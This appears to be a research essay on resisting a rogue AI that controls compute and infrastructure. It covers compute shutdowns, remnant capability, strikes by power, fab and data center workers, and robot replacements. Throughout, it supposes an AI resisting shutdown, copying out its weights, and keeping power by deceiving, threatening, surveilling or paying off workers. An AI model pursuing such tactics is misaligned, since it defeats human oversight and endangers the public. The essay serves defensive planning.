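|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 500 |
| 90% | 10 | 800 |
| 99% | 10 | 980 |

Closing ten sites would remove half of the compute, but removing another quarter would take 500 more closures. The first ten might be enough for people who only wanted to delay the AI's training. People who thought the AI was still dangerous with a tenth of its compute would have to close 810 sites and keep them closed.

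People would also have to keep the sites closed. If each site took 30 days to reopen, they would have to close about 27 a day to keep 810 offline, or one every three days to keep only the ten large ones offline. They would also have to find the sites, and a gigawatt campus is much easier to find than a few racks in an office building.

The small sites could even continue some training together. If DiLoCo's losses grew with the number of sites as they did in the experiments, training across a thousand sites would take nearly four times as much compute as training in one place. The small sites' 50% would then be equivalent to about 13% of the original total in one place, more than two of the large sites. This very rough calculation assumes that the AI would use all of its small sites for training, leaving no compute for anything else.

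Actual AI compute seems less concentrated than in the example. The 13 sites in Epoch AI's first count had about 15% of the world's compute, not 50%. However, a particular rogue AI might control only a few sites, and its compute could then be much more concentrated than the world's.

The remaining computing is more useful to an AI whose weights can be downloaded. Companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone with suitable servers can run them. If such a model went out of control, closing its developer's data centers would not affect copies that others had already downloaded. A model whose weights were private would have to get a copy out before it could run elsewhere.

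Ordinary cloud servers, which have no AI chips, can also run AI models, though slowly, and they aren't counted in the totals for AI compute. To write each word or part of a word, a server has to read all the weights it is using from memory. The newest AI chips can read several terabytes each second, while an ordinary server typically reads a few hundred gigabytes, so the server might write a tenth as fast or less. The gap is wider when many copies of a model work at once, because an AI chip can use each reading of the weights for many tasks. A few ordinary servers would be a poor substitute for an AI data center, but there are millions, and cloud companies rent them out by the hour.

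### Whether to concentrate chips on purpose

Some researchers want governments to make AI compute easier to find and stop. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarizes a 2025 proposal for an international agreement to ban the largest training runs. Member countries would have to register and monitor every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The world's 44 million H100 equivalents could be split into as many as 2.7 million clusters of about that size. Inspectors could never visit that many regularly, but they could watch a few hundred large sites.

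The argument for moving chips into such sites is that officials could lawfully shut them down in an emergency, without anyone damaging anything. Rahman notes that the largest data centers use too much power and land to be hidden. If chips were legal only in monitored sites, any large group of chips elsewhere would be a warning sign.

Better methods of training across sites weaken this argument, since developers could do more with chips outside the monitored buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training spread among many independent computers leaves a regulator with no single point to switch off. It adds that if the trend continues, governments could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within a decade. Requiring chips to be in monitored sites could slow this trend, but only if nearly every country enforced the rule.

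Concentration also creates single points of failure. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. If a country kept all its AI chips in ten equal sites, it could lose a tenth of its AI compute to a fire, flood or missile strike at one of them. By then, hospitals, banks and emergency services might depend on that compute, as might the AI systems helping people respond to a rogue AI.

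A few monitored sites would also be an attractive target for the AI. If it gained control of the shutdown system, or persuaded the people who ran it, it might get most of the country's compute at once. The proposal therefore depends on keeping the shutdown system out of the AI's reach, which would be hardest in the emergencies the system is meant for.

Governments might get some of the benefit without moving any chips. Five companies already own most AI compute, so an order to them could reach hundreds of buildings at once. That would work as long as the companies still controlled their machines. If they had lost control, people would have to go from building to building, and a country with ten large sites would have a much better chance of finishing in time than one with a thousand small ones.

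## What a capable AI could still do with a fraction of its computing

Even a very successful shutdown would probably leave an AI with some working chips. Losing 90% of its compute would not make it 90% less capable, because it could choose what to give up. It could run fewer copies, run them more slowly, let each one reason for less time or stop training better models.

### What shrinks when compute shrinks

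The number of copies an AI can run at a given speed falls roughly in proportion to its computing power. With a tenth of its chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies, each as fast and as capable as before, or it could run more copies at a slower speed. Slower copies would be a small problem for a plan that takes months, but a serious one for controlling machines in real time.

Copies could also spend less time reasoning. Current models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer, and every word uses compute. Stopping early does little harm to answers on easy questions but much more on hard ones.

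Losing most of its computing would limit an AI's ability to train a successor more than its ability to run existing copies. The essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* explains that training a model on a text takes about three times as much compute as having it write a text of the same length. A cluster of chips that could train a model on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 100 days could instead write 60 trillion tokens in that time, or about 7 million a second. That is enough for 140,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. A hundredth of the cluster would need 27 years to repeat the training, but it could still run about 1,400 copies. Real clusters would run fewer, because writing speed also depends on memory.

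### How much worse a cheaper model is

The quality of an AI's work falls more slowly than its compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the returns from making AI models larger as extremely poor. An AI forced to use a smaller model might therefore do only slightly worse work.

The company Artificial Analysis combines tests of science, knowledge and practical computer work into a single score. In July 2026, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models scored 59, 55 and 51, according to its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). The model that scored 55 cost about half as much per task as the one that scored 59, and the model that scored 51 cost about a fifth as much.

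Shorter reasoning also saves a lot. On its highest setting, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra takes 22.2 minutes per task and costs $6.24, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. On its lowest, it takes 3.6 minutes and costs $1.42. Artificial Analysis gives it a score of 57 on the highest setting and 55 on the next one down. (The index has changed since July, so these scores aren't comparable with those of GPT-5.6.)

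A small drop in score can still matter, because the tasks a model fails when it uses less compute are often the hardest. Ord suggested a simple model in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. If a version that uses less compute fails at twice the rate, its chance falls to 25%. On a one-hour task, the chance falls only from 92% to 84%. An AI with less compute might therefore handle short tasks almost as well as before but fail at many more of its long projects, unless it used extra compute to check its work.

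An AI can also compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 cuts the memory the model needs to a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best downloadable models able to run on a single consumer GPU trailed the leading models by a year or less. Better training, smaller size and compression all contributed to this. An AI reduced to ordinary gaming computers might lose about a year's worth of ability per copy, and it could run far fewer copies.

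### How much progress makes up for lost compute

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later.

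If compute requirements fell as fast as costs, the progress that makes up for a tenfold loss would take

12 months × log(10) / log(13) ≈ 11 months.

An AI that lost 90% of its compute could still match the benchmark results of models 11 months older running with the full amount. A 99% loss is two tenfold losses in a row, so the AI could then match only models about 22 months older.

A comparison from November 2026 suggests that costs are still falling quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But Sol was about five points behind in coding, by Artificial Analysis' figures.

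Prices are also an unreliable guide to compute. OpenAI charges a fifth as much per token for Sol as it did for GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders can't tell how much of that difference is profit. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that the previous version of Sol wrote 10% to 30% more text than the one before it but cost 31% less per task. One reason was a bigger discount for input the model had already processed.

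The 13-fold rate is also an average over time. Just after an AI first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A rogue AI running on chips it controls would not pay that premium, so it would gain nothing when the premium disappeared.

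Another part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which would not help an AI cut off from new ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices for a given performance fall 5- to 10-fold a year, but attributes only about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites similar estimates from Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight months, and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed 4-fold a year. At these rates, a tenfold loss of computing equals 20 to 27 months of algorithmic progress. For an AI limited to its old chips, about two years is therefore a better estimate than 11 months.

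Losing compute might also slow future progress, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes growing compute for training and inference as the basic reason AI improves. According to *The Price of Progress*, about half of the improvement on one hard science test was associated with higher spending on running the models. An AI that lost nine-tenths of its chips would keep the efficiency gains it already had but would find new ones more slowly.

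All these estimates rely on benchmarks, which are easier than most jobs. A reader of Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that real work also involves retries, checking and human approval, and expected the cost of that work to fall much more slowly than the cost of benchmarks. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*. If long, messy projects need much more compute than benchmarks do, losing compute would hurt an AI more than its scores suggest.

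### From a million copies to ten thousand

Suppose a rogue AI runs a million copies of itself, a small number by industry standards. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. A copy never sleeps or takes a weekend off, so it works as many hours as about 4.2 full-time employees.

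The table shows what the AI could do if it lost 90% or 99% of its compute. Each row assumes that every copy does only that job. The conversation figures assume that a copy writes 100 words a second, that people talk at 2.5 words a second, and that the copy does no extra reasoning.

| | All its compute | 10% left | 1% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Full-time employees working the same hours | 4.2 million | 420,000 | 42,000 |
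| Conversations at the same time | 40 million | 4 million | 400,000 |
| People it could check for one minute a day | 1.44 billion | 144 million | 14.4 million |

Even after the larger loss, the AI could still plan. A few hundred copies could work on strategy, and another hundred thousand would probably add little. It could also still persuade people if it concentrated on those it most needed, such as officials, engineers and repair crews, but it could no longer hold long conversations with a whole population.

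Running important equipment might not take many copies of the AI either. Ordinary software, which needs no AI chips, already does most of the moment-to-moment control in power plants and factories. With 10,000 copies, the AI could assign ten to each of a thousand sites.

Mass surveillance would be reduced much more, because the work grows with the number of people. With all its compute, the AI could check each of the United States' roughly 342 million residents for several minutes a day. With a tenth of it, the AI could check about 42% of them for one minute a day, and with a hundredth, about 4%. It could use simple programs to decide whom to check, much as a spam filter sorts email, but the cruder the filter, the more people it would miss.

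A robot's own chips can handle balance and simple movements, so it might keep working through a data center failure. But deciding what thousands of robots should do next could take much more compute. If each copy of the AI could direct 20 robots, a drop from a million copies to 10,000 would reduce the number of robots it could direct from 20 million to 200,000. That would be far too few for an AI that needed millions of robots to replace human workers, but it might be enough to guard and repair the AI's most important sites.

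Losing computing power would shrink some parts of a large research program faster than others. Ord analyzed "swarms," groups of AI agents working on the same task, and found that having ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens (summarized by Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 475*). A swarm that lost 90% of its agents would therefore keep 20% to 33% of its effective effort, and one that lost 99% would keep roughly 4% to 11%. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also points out that, in research in general, having more researchers doesn't guarantee that they can all be useful at once. But experiments that run on AI chips would shrink in proportion to the number of chips.

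The AI could avoid some of these losses by switching to a model that needs less computing. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model. Their figures imply that this is 11 to 57 times as many as the chips could run using the most capable models. After a 90% loss, the AI could still run a million copies, though less capable ones. After a 99% loss, it could run between 110,000 and 570,000. It would probably use a mixture, with a few of its best copies making plans and many less capable ones doing routine work.

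The AI would also drop its least valuable work first. Suppose 5% of its million copies do essential work, such as guarding its servers and directing repairs. After a 90% loss it would have 100,000 copies, twice as many as that work needs. After a 99% loss it would have 10,000, a fifth as many as it needs. Losing those last 90,000 copies would endanger the AI far more than losing the first 900,000.

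### Whether controlling a society takes scale

People who think a small remnant would stay dangerous can point to tasks that AI has already done with modest resources. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test for about $1,000 each. At $3 an hour per AI chip, $1,000 would rent an eight-chip server for less than two days. A remnant could also be large enough to solve some scientific problems. OpenAI reportedly used a swarm of 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. A system of a million copies could still run 10,000 after losing 99% of its compute, though the swarm may have used more compute per agent.

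Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra copies of an AI mostly help it solve problems faster and add much less to its ability to solve harder ones. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Naam concludes that huge numbers of copies are unlikely to produce repeated breakthroughs with today's models. If that is right, an AI that lost most of its copies would work more slowly but would not be much less clever.

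However, controlling a country differs from hacking a browser or proving a theorem because it takes continuous work rather than a single success. A government has to collect information, settle disputes, keep supplies moving and respond to resistance in thousands of places every day, and failing in a few of them gives its opponents somewhere to organize. An AI that had lost 90% of its compute might still be able to defend its data centers but have to stop watching most neighborhoods. People there could then share information, hide equipment or persuade repair crews to stay home.

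*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives another reason to think scale matters. AI companies increasingly improve results by using more compute each time a model runs. If this kind of compute grew rapidly, Ord expects that downloadable models would become somewhat less important, since a model's weights are less useful without the compute to run it well. A rogue AI in hiding would have the same difficulty.

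A rogue AI left with 1% of its original compute would be in a weak position if people still controlled large data centers running models of similar ability. They could use those models to search for it, repair damaged software and warn the public. But a blackout that shut down the rogue AI's servers could shut down theirs as well. Sabotage may change little if both sides lose equally, though even a small loss could be valuable if it falls mainly on the rogue AI.

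A fraction of its computing is most likely to be enough for an AI to commit a single act of harm, and least likely to be enough for lasting control of a large population. An AI could also aim for something in between. It might control a few power plants, data centers and factories, threaten people who interfered, and otherwise let them manage most of their own affairs. That would take far less computing than governing everyone, but it would leave people freer to prepare their next attempt to stop it.

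Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could have an AI run a simulated power company for several months while other players tried to disrupt it, then repeat the test with 10% and 1% of the AI's compute. If it did nearly as well with 1%, destroying only part of an AI's compute would do little to stop it. A sharp decline at 10% would support the view that an AI needs a lot of compute to keep control. Similar tests could have an AI direct thousands of robots or monitor a simulated city, and measure how many robots or people one copy could direct or monitor.

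It would also help to measure larger teams of agents. In one of Ord's calculations, a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent and could finish in half the time, but nobody can safely extend that result to a million agents. If large teams waste most of their effort, an AI could lose many copies and still get almost as much done. If they are better than small teams at dividing up hard problems, each lost copy would reduce its output more.

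## Strikes by power, chip plant and data center workers, and robots as replacements

An AI that kept only a hundredth of its compute would still need someone to look after the machines. Workers can strike without damaging anything, and strikes have sometimes achieved more than sabotage. In 1974 a strike that cut Northern Ireland's electricity brought down its government in two weeks.

### What the workers do, and how long a site runs without them

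Equinix, a large data center operator, expects a maintenance engineer in Slough, England, to inspect the site, respond to alarms, and service and repair the backup batteries, generators and chillers. Other technicians replace failed servers and cables. Most of this work can wait a day or two, so a data center can run unattended for a while if nothing important breaks. Most large power plants and fabs need people more constantly. These are rough figures for typical sites:

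| Site | Staff | Daily work | Every few weeks or months | Yearly or less often | How long it might run without staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-megawatt data center | 50 to 150 | Rounds, alarms, failed servers | Generator tests, filters, coolant checks | Servicing of chillers, batteries and electrical equipment | Days to weeks |
| Large gas power plant | 25 to 50 | Control room, rounds, water treatment | Filters, valves, small repairs | Turbine inspections and overhauls | Hours to days |
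| Nuclear power plant | 500 to 1,000 | Control room, safety checks | Tests of safety systems | Refueling every 18 to 24 months | Operators would shut it down before leaving |
| Advanced fab | 2,000 or more | Stopped machines, measurements, chemical supplies | Cleaning machines and replacing worn parts | Major overhauls | Hours before output falls |

Outside contractors do much of the yearly work, so in the long run a site needs more people than it has on staff. A gas plant with 30 employees might bring in more than a hundred people to overhaul a turbine. Wind farms, solar farms and many hydroelectric plants need far fewer people. Operators already run many of them remotely, with nobody on site for days at a time.

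A site can also lose a lot of its staff before it stops. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. In an emergency, two people could cover it by working 12-hour shifts with no days off. The post could therefore stay filled after more than half its staff had left, though the remaining two would soon be exhausted and have no time for maintenance.

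Data centers are the easiest of these sites to keep running with a small crew. A 100-megawatt site might hold about 8,000 servers with eight AI chips each. If 2% to 5% of the servers failed each month, the range recorded at IBM, technicians would have to repair 5 to 13 a day. A dozen people could probably keep up. If all the technicians left, the site would lose only 6% to 14% of its servers in three months. A broken pump or chiller could stop many more servers at once, and repairing it takes different skills.

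### How power workers brought down a government

In May 1974 the Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant workers who wanted Northern Ireland to remain British, called a general strike against a new government in which Protestant unionists shared power with mostly Catholic nationalists. Britain had published its plans for an elected assembly in March 1973, according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, and the power-sharing government had been in office for less than five months.

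Many people went to work as usual on the first morning, but The Irish News describes four-hourly power cuts starting at 7 a.m. By lunchtime several large factories had closed because they had no electricity, so the power workers had halted the work of people who might never have joined the strike.

*Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a press report in Papers Past from the fifth day of the strike, put the electricity supply at about half of what the province needed. It later fell to around a third of normal. Hume (1974), the minister responsible for electricity, told the assembly on May 21 that electricity was the key to the crisis. Only two power stations were still running, both at greatly reduced output.

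The government couldn't find enough replacements. Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers* recounts that about 40% of the staff at one of the two stations were still coming to work. But Hume had heard that if they were allowed to work, the other station would close completely. Ministers also learned that the British Army could not run the power stations alone. The government collapsed on May 28, and London took over.

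Violence also played a large part. Loyalist paramilitaries blocked roads and forced people to leave their workplaces. They killed 39 civilians during the two weeks, 33 of them in bombings in the Republic of Ireland. No one can know how many people would have stayed at home without the threats.

But the strike also had real support, which grew after the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, called the strikers "spongers" on television. A march of people who wanted to return to work drew only about 200. The strikers let hospitals, bakeries and waterworks keep running, which probably made the disruption easier for their supporters to bear.

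An AI might have survived the same power cuts. If its data centers normally used 5% of the province's electricity, a third of normal output would still have been more than six times what they needed. To stop an AI that controlled distribution, the strikers would have had to cut nearly all power, including the supply to hospitals. They threatened a complete shutdown in 1974 but never carried it out.

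The government also had to care about people left without electricity. It needed the population's consent, had no army of its own and couldn't make Wilson send troops to the power stations. An AI wouldn't have to resign, but it would still need some order if it depended on human workers. A turbine operator can't keep a plant running without fuel to drive to work or food in the shops.

### Coal stocks and the British miners' strikes

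Strikes by British coal miners took longer to affect the power supply, because power stations could stockpile coal. In January 1972 the miners went on strike for higher pay. Other workers refused to move coal, so power stations ran short even though there were still stocks elsewhere in the country. The government declared a state of emergency after a month, and by the end of February the miners had won a large pay rise.

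The miners took action against the government again in the winter of 1973–74, when their ban on overtime reduced coal production during an international oil crisis. From January, the government allowed most businesses electricity on only three days a week. The miners began a full strike in February. Edward Heath, the prime minister, called an election over who governed the country and lost office.

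The Conservatives prepared for the next strike. In 1977 Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative member of Parliament, drew up a plan that included building up coal stocks at power stations, arranging coal imports, and equipping stations to burn oil as well. When the miners struck again in March 1984, power stations had enough fuel to keep supplying electricity. The strike lasted almost a year, and the miners went back without an agreement.

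The 1984 strike also differed in ways besides coal stocks. It began in spring, as demand for electricity was falling. The union never held a national ballot, and many miners, especially in Nottinghamshire, kept working. The government was also ready to use the police on a large scale, and they made more than 11,000 arrests.

The mines that kept working and the extra oil made the coal stocks last much longer. A three-month reserve at power stations would last a year if working mines, oil and imports replaced three-quarters of the supply the strike had cut off. A strike that most workers join can therefore fail if the rest produce enough.

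The miners had rare skills, but these gave them little leverage once the government had stockpiled coal. Control room operators at power plants have more leverage because grid-scale batteries hold only a few hours of electricity, so customers would notice quickly if the operators left. A strike by chip workers would have a much less immediate effect. Even at every fab, it would at first only limit an AI's growth.

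### How much output Samsung lost

The chipmaker Samsung has had several labor disputes since 2024. On the night of April 23, 2026, many workers skipped a shift after a protest over pay. According to the union, output fell 58% in the foundry business, which makes chips designed by other companies, and 18% in memory (Reuters, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*, 2026).

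The figures came from the side that wanted the effect to look large. TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) reports that they measured how many wafers moved between machines during the shift, which differs somewhat from the number of chips finished. Even if Samsung never made up the lost foundry work, losing 58% of one eight-hour shift would have reduced its annual foundry output by only about 0.05%.

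The union then planned an 18-day strike starting on May 21. *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly 45,000 people intended to take part, which would have made it the largest strike in the chip industry's history. Samsung said that a strike by about 5,000 workers in July 2024 had not disrupted production. But TrendForce reports that Samsung would have struggled to replace so many people in 2026.

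Samsung began slowing production before the strike by starting fewer new wafers, because some wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps. Gioino reports that each one Samsung had to throw away would cost $20,000. Restarting and stabilizing the lines could have taken two to three weeks after the strike, TrendForce reports, so an 18-day strike might have disrupted production for up to 39 days. Analysts still expected the strike to affect only 3% to 4% of the supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, because much of the work would have continued.

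A chip plant needs far fewer people to protect it than to run it normally. Kim's *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling* (2026) reports that Samsung told a court that about 7,000 of the roughly 78,000 employees in its chip division had to keep working to maintain safety and prevent wafers from spoiling. The unions thought weekend staffing would be enough. The court ordered them to maintain normal staffing for this work but left room for the unions' interpretation. Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action* puts the penalty for violations at 100 million won a day, or about $66,000.

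If Samsung's estimate is right, an AI could preserve a chipmaker's plants with about 9% of the usual staff and try to restart production later. That might be enough if the AI could wait. But 7,000 skilled people is a lot to recruit from a workforce that has just walked out.

The strike did not take place. South Korea's government threatened to use emergency powers to end it, and the union suspended its plans the night before it was due to start, Newsday (2026) reported. Samsung agreed to pay about 78,000 employees bonuses of roughly $370,000 each, and nearly 74% of the union members who voted accepted, according to DW. The bonuses would total about $29 billion. Samsung could afford them because the AI boom had made its memory chips highly profitable.

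The deal also divided the workforce, because employees outside the chip division thought it favored chip workers. Fan (2026) reported in June, in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, that the largest union had since lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority. By November, workers were forming a sixth union, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026). Nobody at Samsung seems to have intended this, but an AI could deliberately pay some groups well to give them less reason to support the others.

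Some workers already see AI as a threat to their jobs. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that unions in other industries responded to the Samsung deal by demanding large bonuses and protection from automation. A union that wants a share of AI's profits has a reason to keep the industry running, though its members might act differently if they thought their lives were in danger.

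Workers outside the chip companies can also slow them down. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that a strike by South Korean concrete truck drivers in June 2026 disrupted construction of new plants for Samsung and SK Hynix. Existing plants could keep producing, so a strike like this mostly delays expansion.

### Data center workers have rarely gone on strike

No strike in 2025 or 2026 seems to have stopped a large AI data center. The closest case is a five-day strike in Australia in 2026 by employees of DXC, which runs computer systems for government agencies and banks. According to HR Leader, the union's members included systems engineers, database administrators and infrastructure specialists.

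DXC used contingency plans when the strikers refused to work overtime or be on call during a weekend by-election. The electoral commission said its work would not be affected, Information Age reported, and a large bank also expected no disruption. Customers have a reason to sound calm in public, but five days is short enough for managers and other staff to cover for strikers, and it gives equipment little time to break.

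In September 2026, about 14,000 security guards in California voted to authorize a strike. According to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026), they guard offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies but work for separate security firms. Losing guards at an office wouldn't stop any AI chips. But like these guards, many of the people around AI companies don't work for them directly, which could make it harder to know whether an AI was the real customer.

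Some data center staff have started to form unions. CODE-CWA's *Data Center Operators of Colorado-CWA Union Celebrates NLRB Election Victory* describes operators who work 12-hour shifts to staff a small data center that serves the Colorado Lottery around the clock. In 2026, workers at a combined power plant and bitcoin mine in New York State joined a union of electrical workers. About half of them do ordinary power plant work, and the others look after the mining computers (IBEW, 2026). Workers who went on strike at a site like that could withhold both its electricity and its computing.

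Construction workers have more experience with unions but are divided about AI. In the United States, a federation of building unions made agreements with Meta, BlackRock and OpenAI in 2026 to fund apprenticeships and hire more union members, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). Many members complained about working conditions, including 58-hour weeks at one site. But one union officer argued that if unions refused the work, it would go to states where unions are weaker.

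Only 11% of American building trades workers belong to a union, according to Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), so companies facing a union boycott would still have many other people to hire.

The public would probably side with the strikers. Labor Notes cites a national survey in which 75% of Americans opposed new data centers in their counties, and voters passed 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict them in November 2026. But opposing a new building requires very little sacrifice from a voter, much less than giving up a job or going without electricity because other people have given up their jobs.

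### Pay, threats and untrained replacements

An AI would need relatively few people to run its data centers for a short time. If every 100 megawatts took 100 workers, 20 gigawatts of large AI sites would need 20,000. Paying each a bonus as large as Samsung's would cost $7.4 billion, or about 3% of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026. The AI would also need many more people to run power plants, maintain the grid and do contract work, but with access to a large company's money, it could offer most of them several times their usual wages.

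Money might become useless in an open conflict, because banks could close and shops could run out of goods. The AI might then offer workers food, medicine or electricity instead. Workers might still refuse any offer if they believed the AI would kill them once it had enough robots. But one worker's refusal would hardly change that danger, and accepting could feed the worker's family for the winter.

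The AI might use threats instead. Northern Ireland's paramilitaries frightened many people into staying away from work, but frightening people into doing difficult work well is harder. An engineer quoted by TrendForce estimated that poor management of equipment alone could cut memory output by 10% to 20%. Frightened or resentful staff could easily cause a loss like that without anyone refusing to work. An AI watching through cameras and sensors might notice more mistakes than a human supervisor, but it would still need someone competent to correct them.

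Deception could work better than threats, since few people would strike against an employer they thought was normal. The deception would be harder to keep up after blackouts or a public warning, when workers would have reason to ask where their orders came from.

Finding trained replacements would take longer than finding willing ones. A new technician can learn to replace servers within weeks, but control room operators usually train for months, and those at nuclear plants often train for a year and a half or more. Data centers already struggle to keep staff. In a survey by the Uptime Institute (2025), almost a quarter of 318 respondents named retention among their organization's greatest challenges.

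An AI could shorten the training by guiding people through earpieces and cameras, as Cotra has suggested. This would suit jobs with clear steps, such as unplugging a failed server or reading a gauge. It would be much less suitable for high-voltage work, where one mistake can kill the worker and cut power to the site. A novice may also fail to mention a smell, a vibration or a slightly loose part that an experienced mechanic would notice, leaving the AI with no reason to ask about it.

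The effect of a strike depends largely on how many experienced workers stay. Suppose a site normally has 100 skilled workers, each able to supervise four novices. If 20 stayed, they could supervise 80 newcomers, who might do the routine work adequately. If none stayed, the AI would have to train 100 newcomers while the site was running. This is one reason the Northern Irish station could still be useful with 40% of its staff, while soldiers alone could not replace everyone.

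### What robots can do, and what still needs hands

Robots already do some data center work, mostly where they handle objects in known places. Robotic arms have fetched backup tapes for decades. Some operators send wheeled or four-legged robots on rounds to photograph equipment, read gauges and look for hot spots. Researchers have built machines that can swap disks or clean the optical connectors on network cables. People usually still have to slide out heavy servers, trace coolant leaks and replace circuit breakers.

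Companies could design new data centers to make repairs easier for robots, with wider aisles and parts that slide out in one movement. They could also install spare servers. Software could then switch to a spare when a server failed, without anyone removing the broken one. If 10% of servers were spares and 2% failed each month, a site could go about five months before running out of spares. But spare servers wouldn't help with a leaking pipe, and existing buildings would need expensive changes to suit robots.

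In power plants, drones and crawling robots look for cracks and thin metal in boilers, pipes and tanks. Remotely operated machines work in parts of nuclear plants where radiation would harm people. Most of these robots find faults or do one narrow job. Rebuilding a pump or welding a boiler tube still takes a crew, who may first have to remove insulation, build scaffolding and free rusted bolts.

Humanoid robots could in principle use the crew's ladders and tools. But the best-known ones at work each do a single task, such as moving boxes, and are still far from being able to take apart a gas turbine.

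Fabs are more automated than either data centers or power plants. Vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between machines, and robotic arms inside the machines load and unload them, so an engineer may never touch a wafer during normal production. People step in when, for example, a machine drifts out of its limits, a chamber needs cleaning or a part wears out. A large fab has hundreds of machines, and wafers pass through many of them repeatedly, so delays in servicing a few can hold up the rest. If the union's figures are even roughly right, wafer movement on Samsung's foundry lines fell by more than half in a single shift, even though the robots were still in place.

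## How an AI operator could protect infrastructure, and what that would cost

An AI that was short of repair crews and robots could try to prevent damage instead. Power companies and data center operators already take many of the measures it might use, such as building fences, buying generators and practicing for attacks. The AI could apply them with different priorities, and perhaps faster.

### Standards and exercises

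NERC introduced a mandatory standard for the physical security of American substations in 2015, two years after a serious attack in California, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*. Companies must identify the substations whose loss could destabilize a large part of the grid, assess the threats to them and write a security plan, which an outside reviewer checks. The engineering company Burns & McDonnell says the standard directly affects about 5% of transmission substations.

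Changing such a standard takes years. Federal regulators ordered NERC to act on the rules in December 2022, and NERC submitted a revised version for approval in July 2026, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. Under the revision, companies would have to explain more carefully how they decide which substations are critical, but the standard would still cover the same kinds of site. An AI running a utility could rewrite the utility's own rules in an afternoon, but it would need about as long as anyone else to build a wall.

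HSToday's *Interdependency* describes how utilities decide where to spend their security budgets. They sort equipment into "diamonds," which are too important to lose, and "pencils," which are expendable. They then describe the attackers they need to be ready for and design protection against them. An AI could use the same method but choose different diamonds. It would give priority to the substations that supply its data centers, and might leave a city's substations with less protection than they have now.

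Power companies also practice through GridEx, an exercise held every two years to test how the industry responds to and recovers from coordinated cyber and physical attacks (Graham, *GridEx VIII*). More than 370 organizations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). The association also reports that NERC published the lessons in March 2026 and will run the next exercise in 2027.

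GridEx mainly takes up staff time. It can show that two companies have incompatible emergency plans, but nobody damages real equipment, so it is a poor test of how long repairs would take. An AI could simulate thousands of attacks a day and adjust its plans after each one. It would still need crews who knew the plans and were willing to follow them.

These are rough figures for the main physical and technical measures:

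| Measure | Purpose | Cost | Time to put in place | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls, cameras and guards at a substation | Stop or delay intruders | $1 million to $10 million, plus guards' pay | Months to 2 years | Protects only that site |
| Spare transformers | Shorten repairs | Several million dollars each | 2 years or more | They have to fit the site, and crews have to install them |
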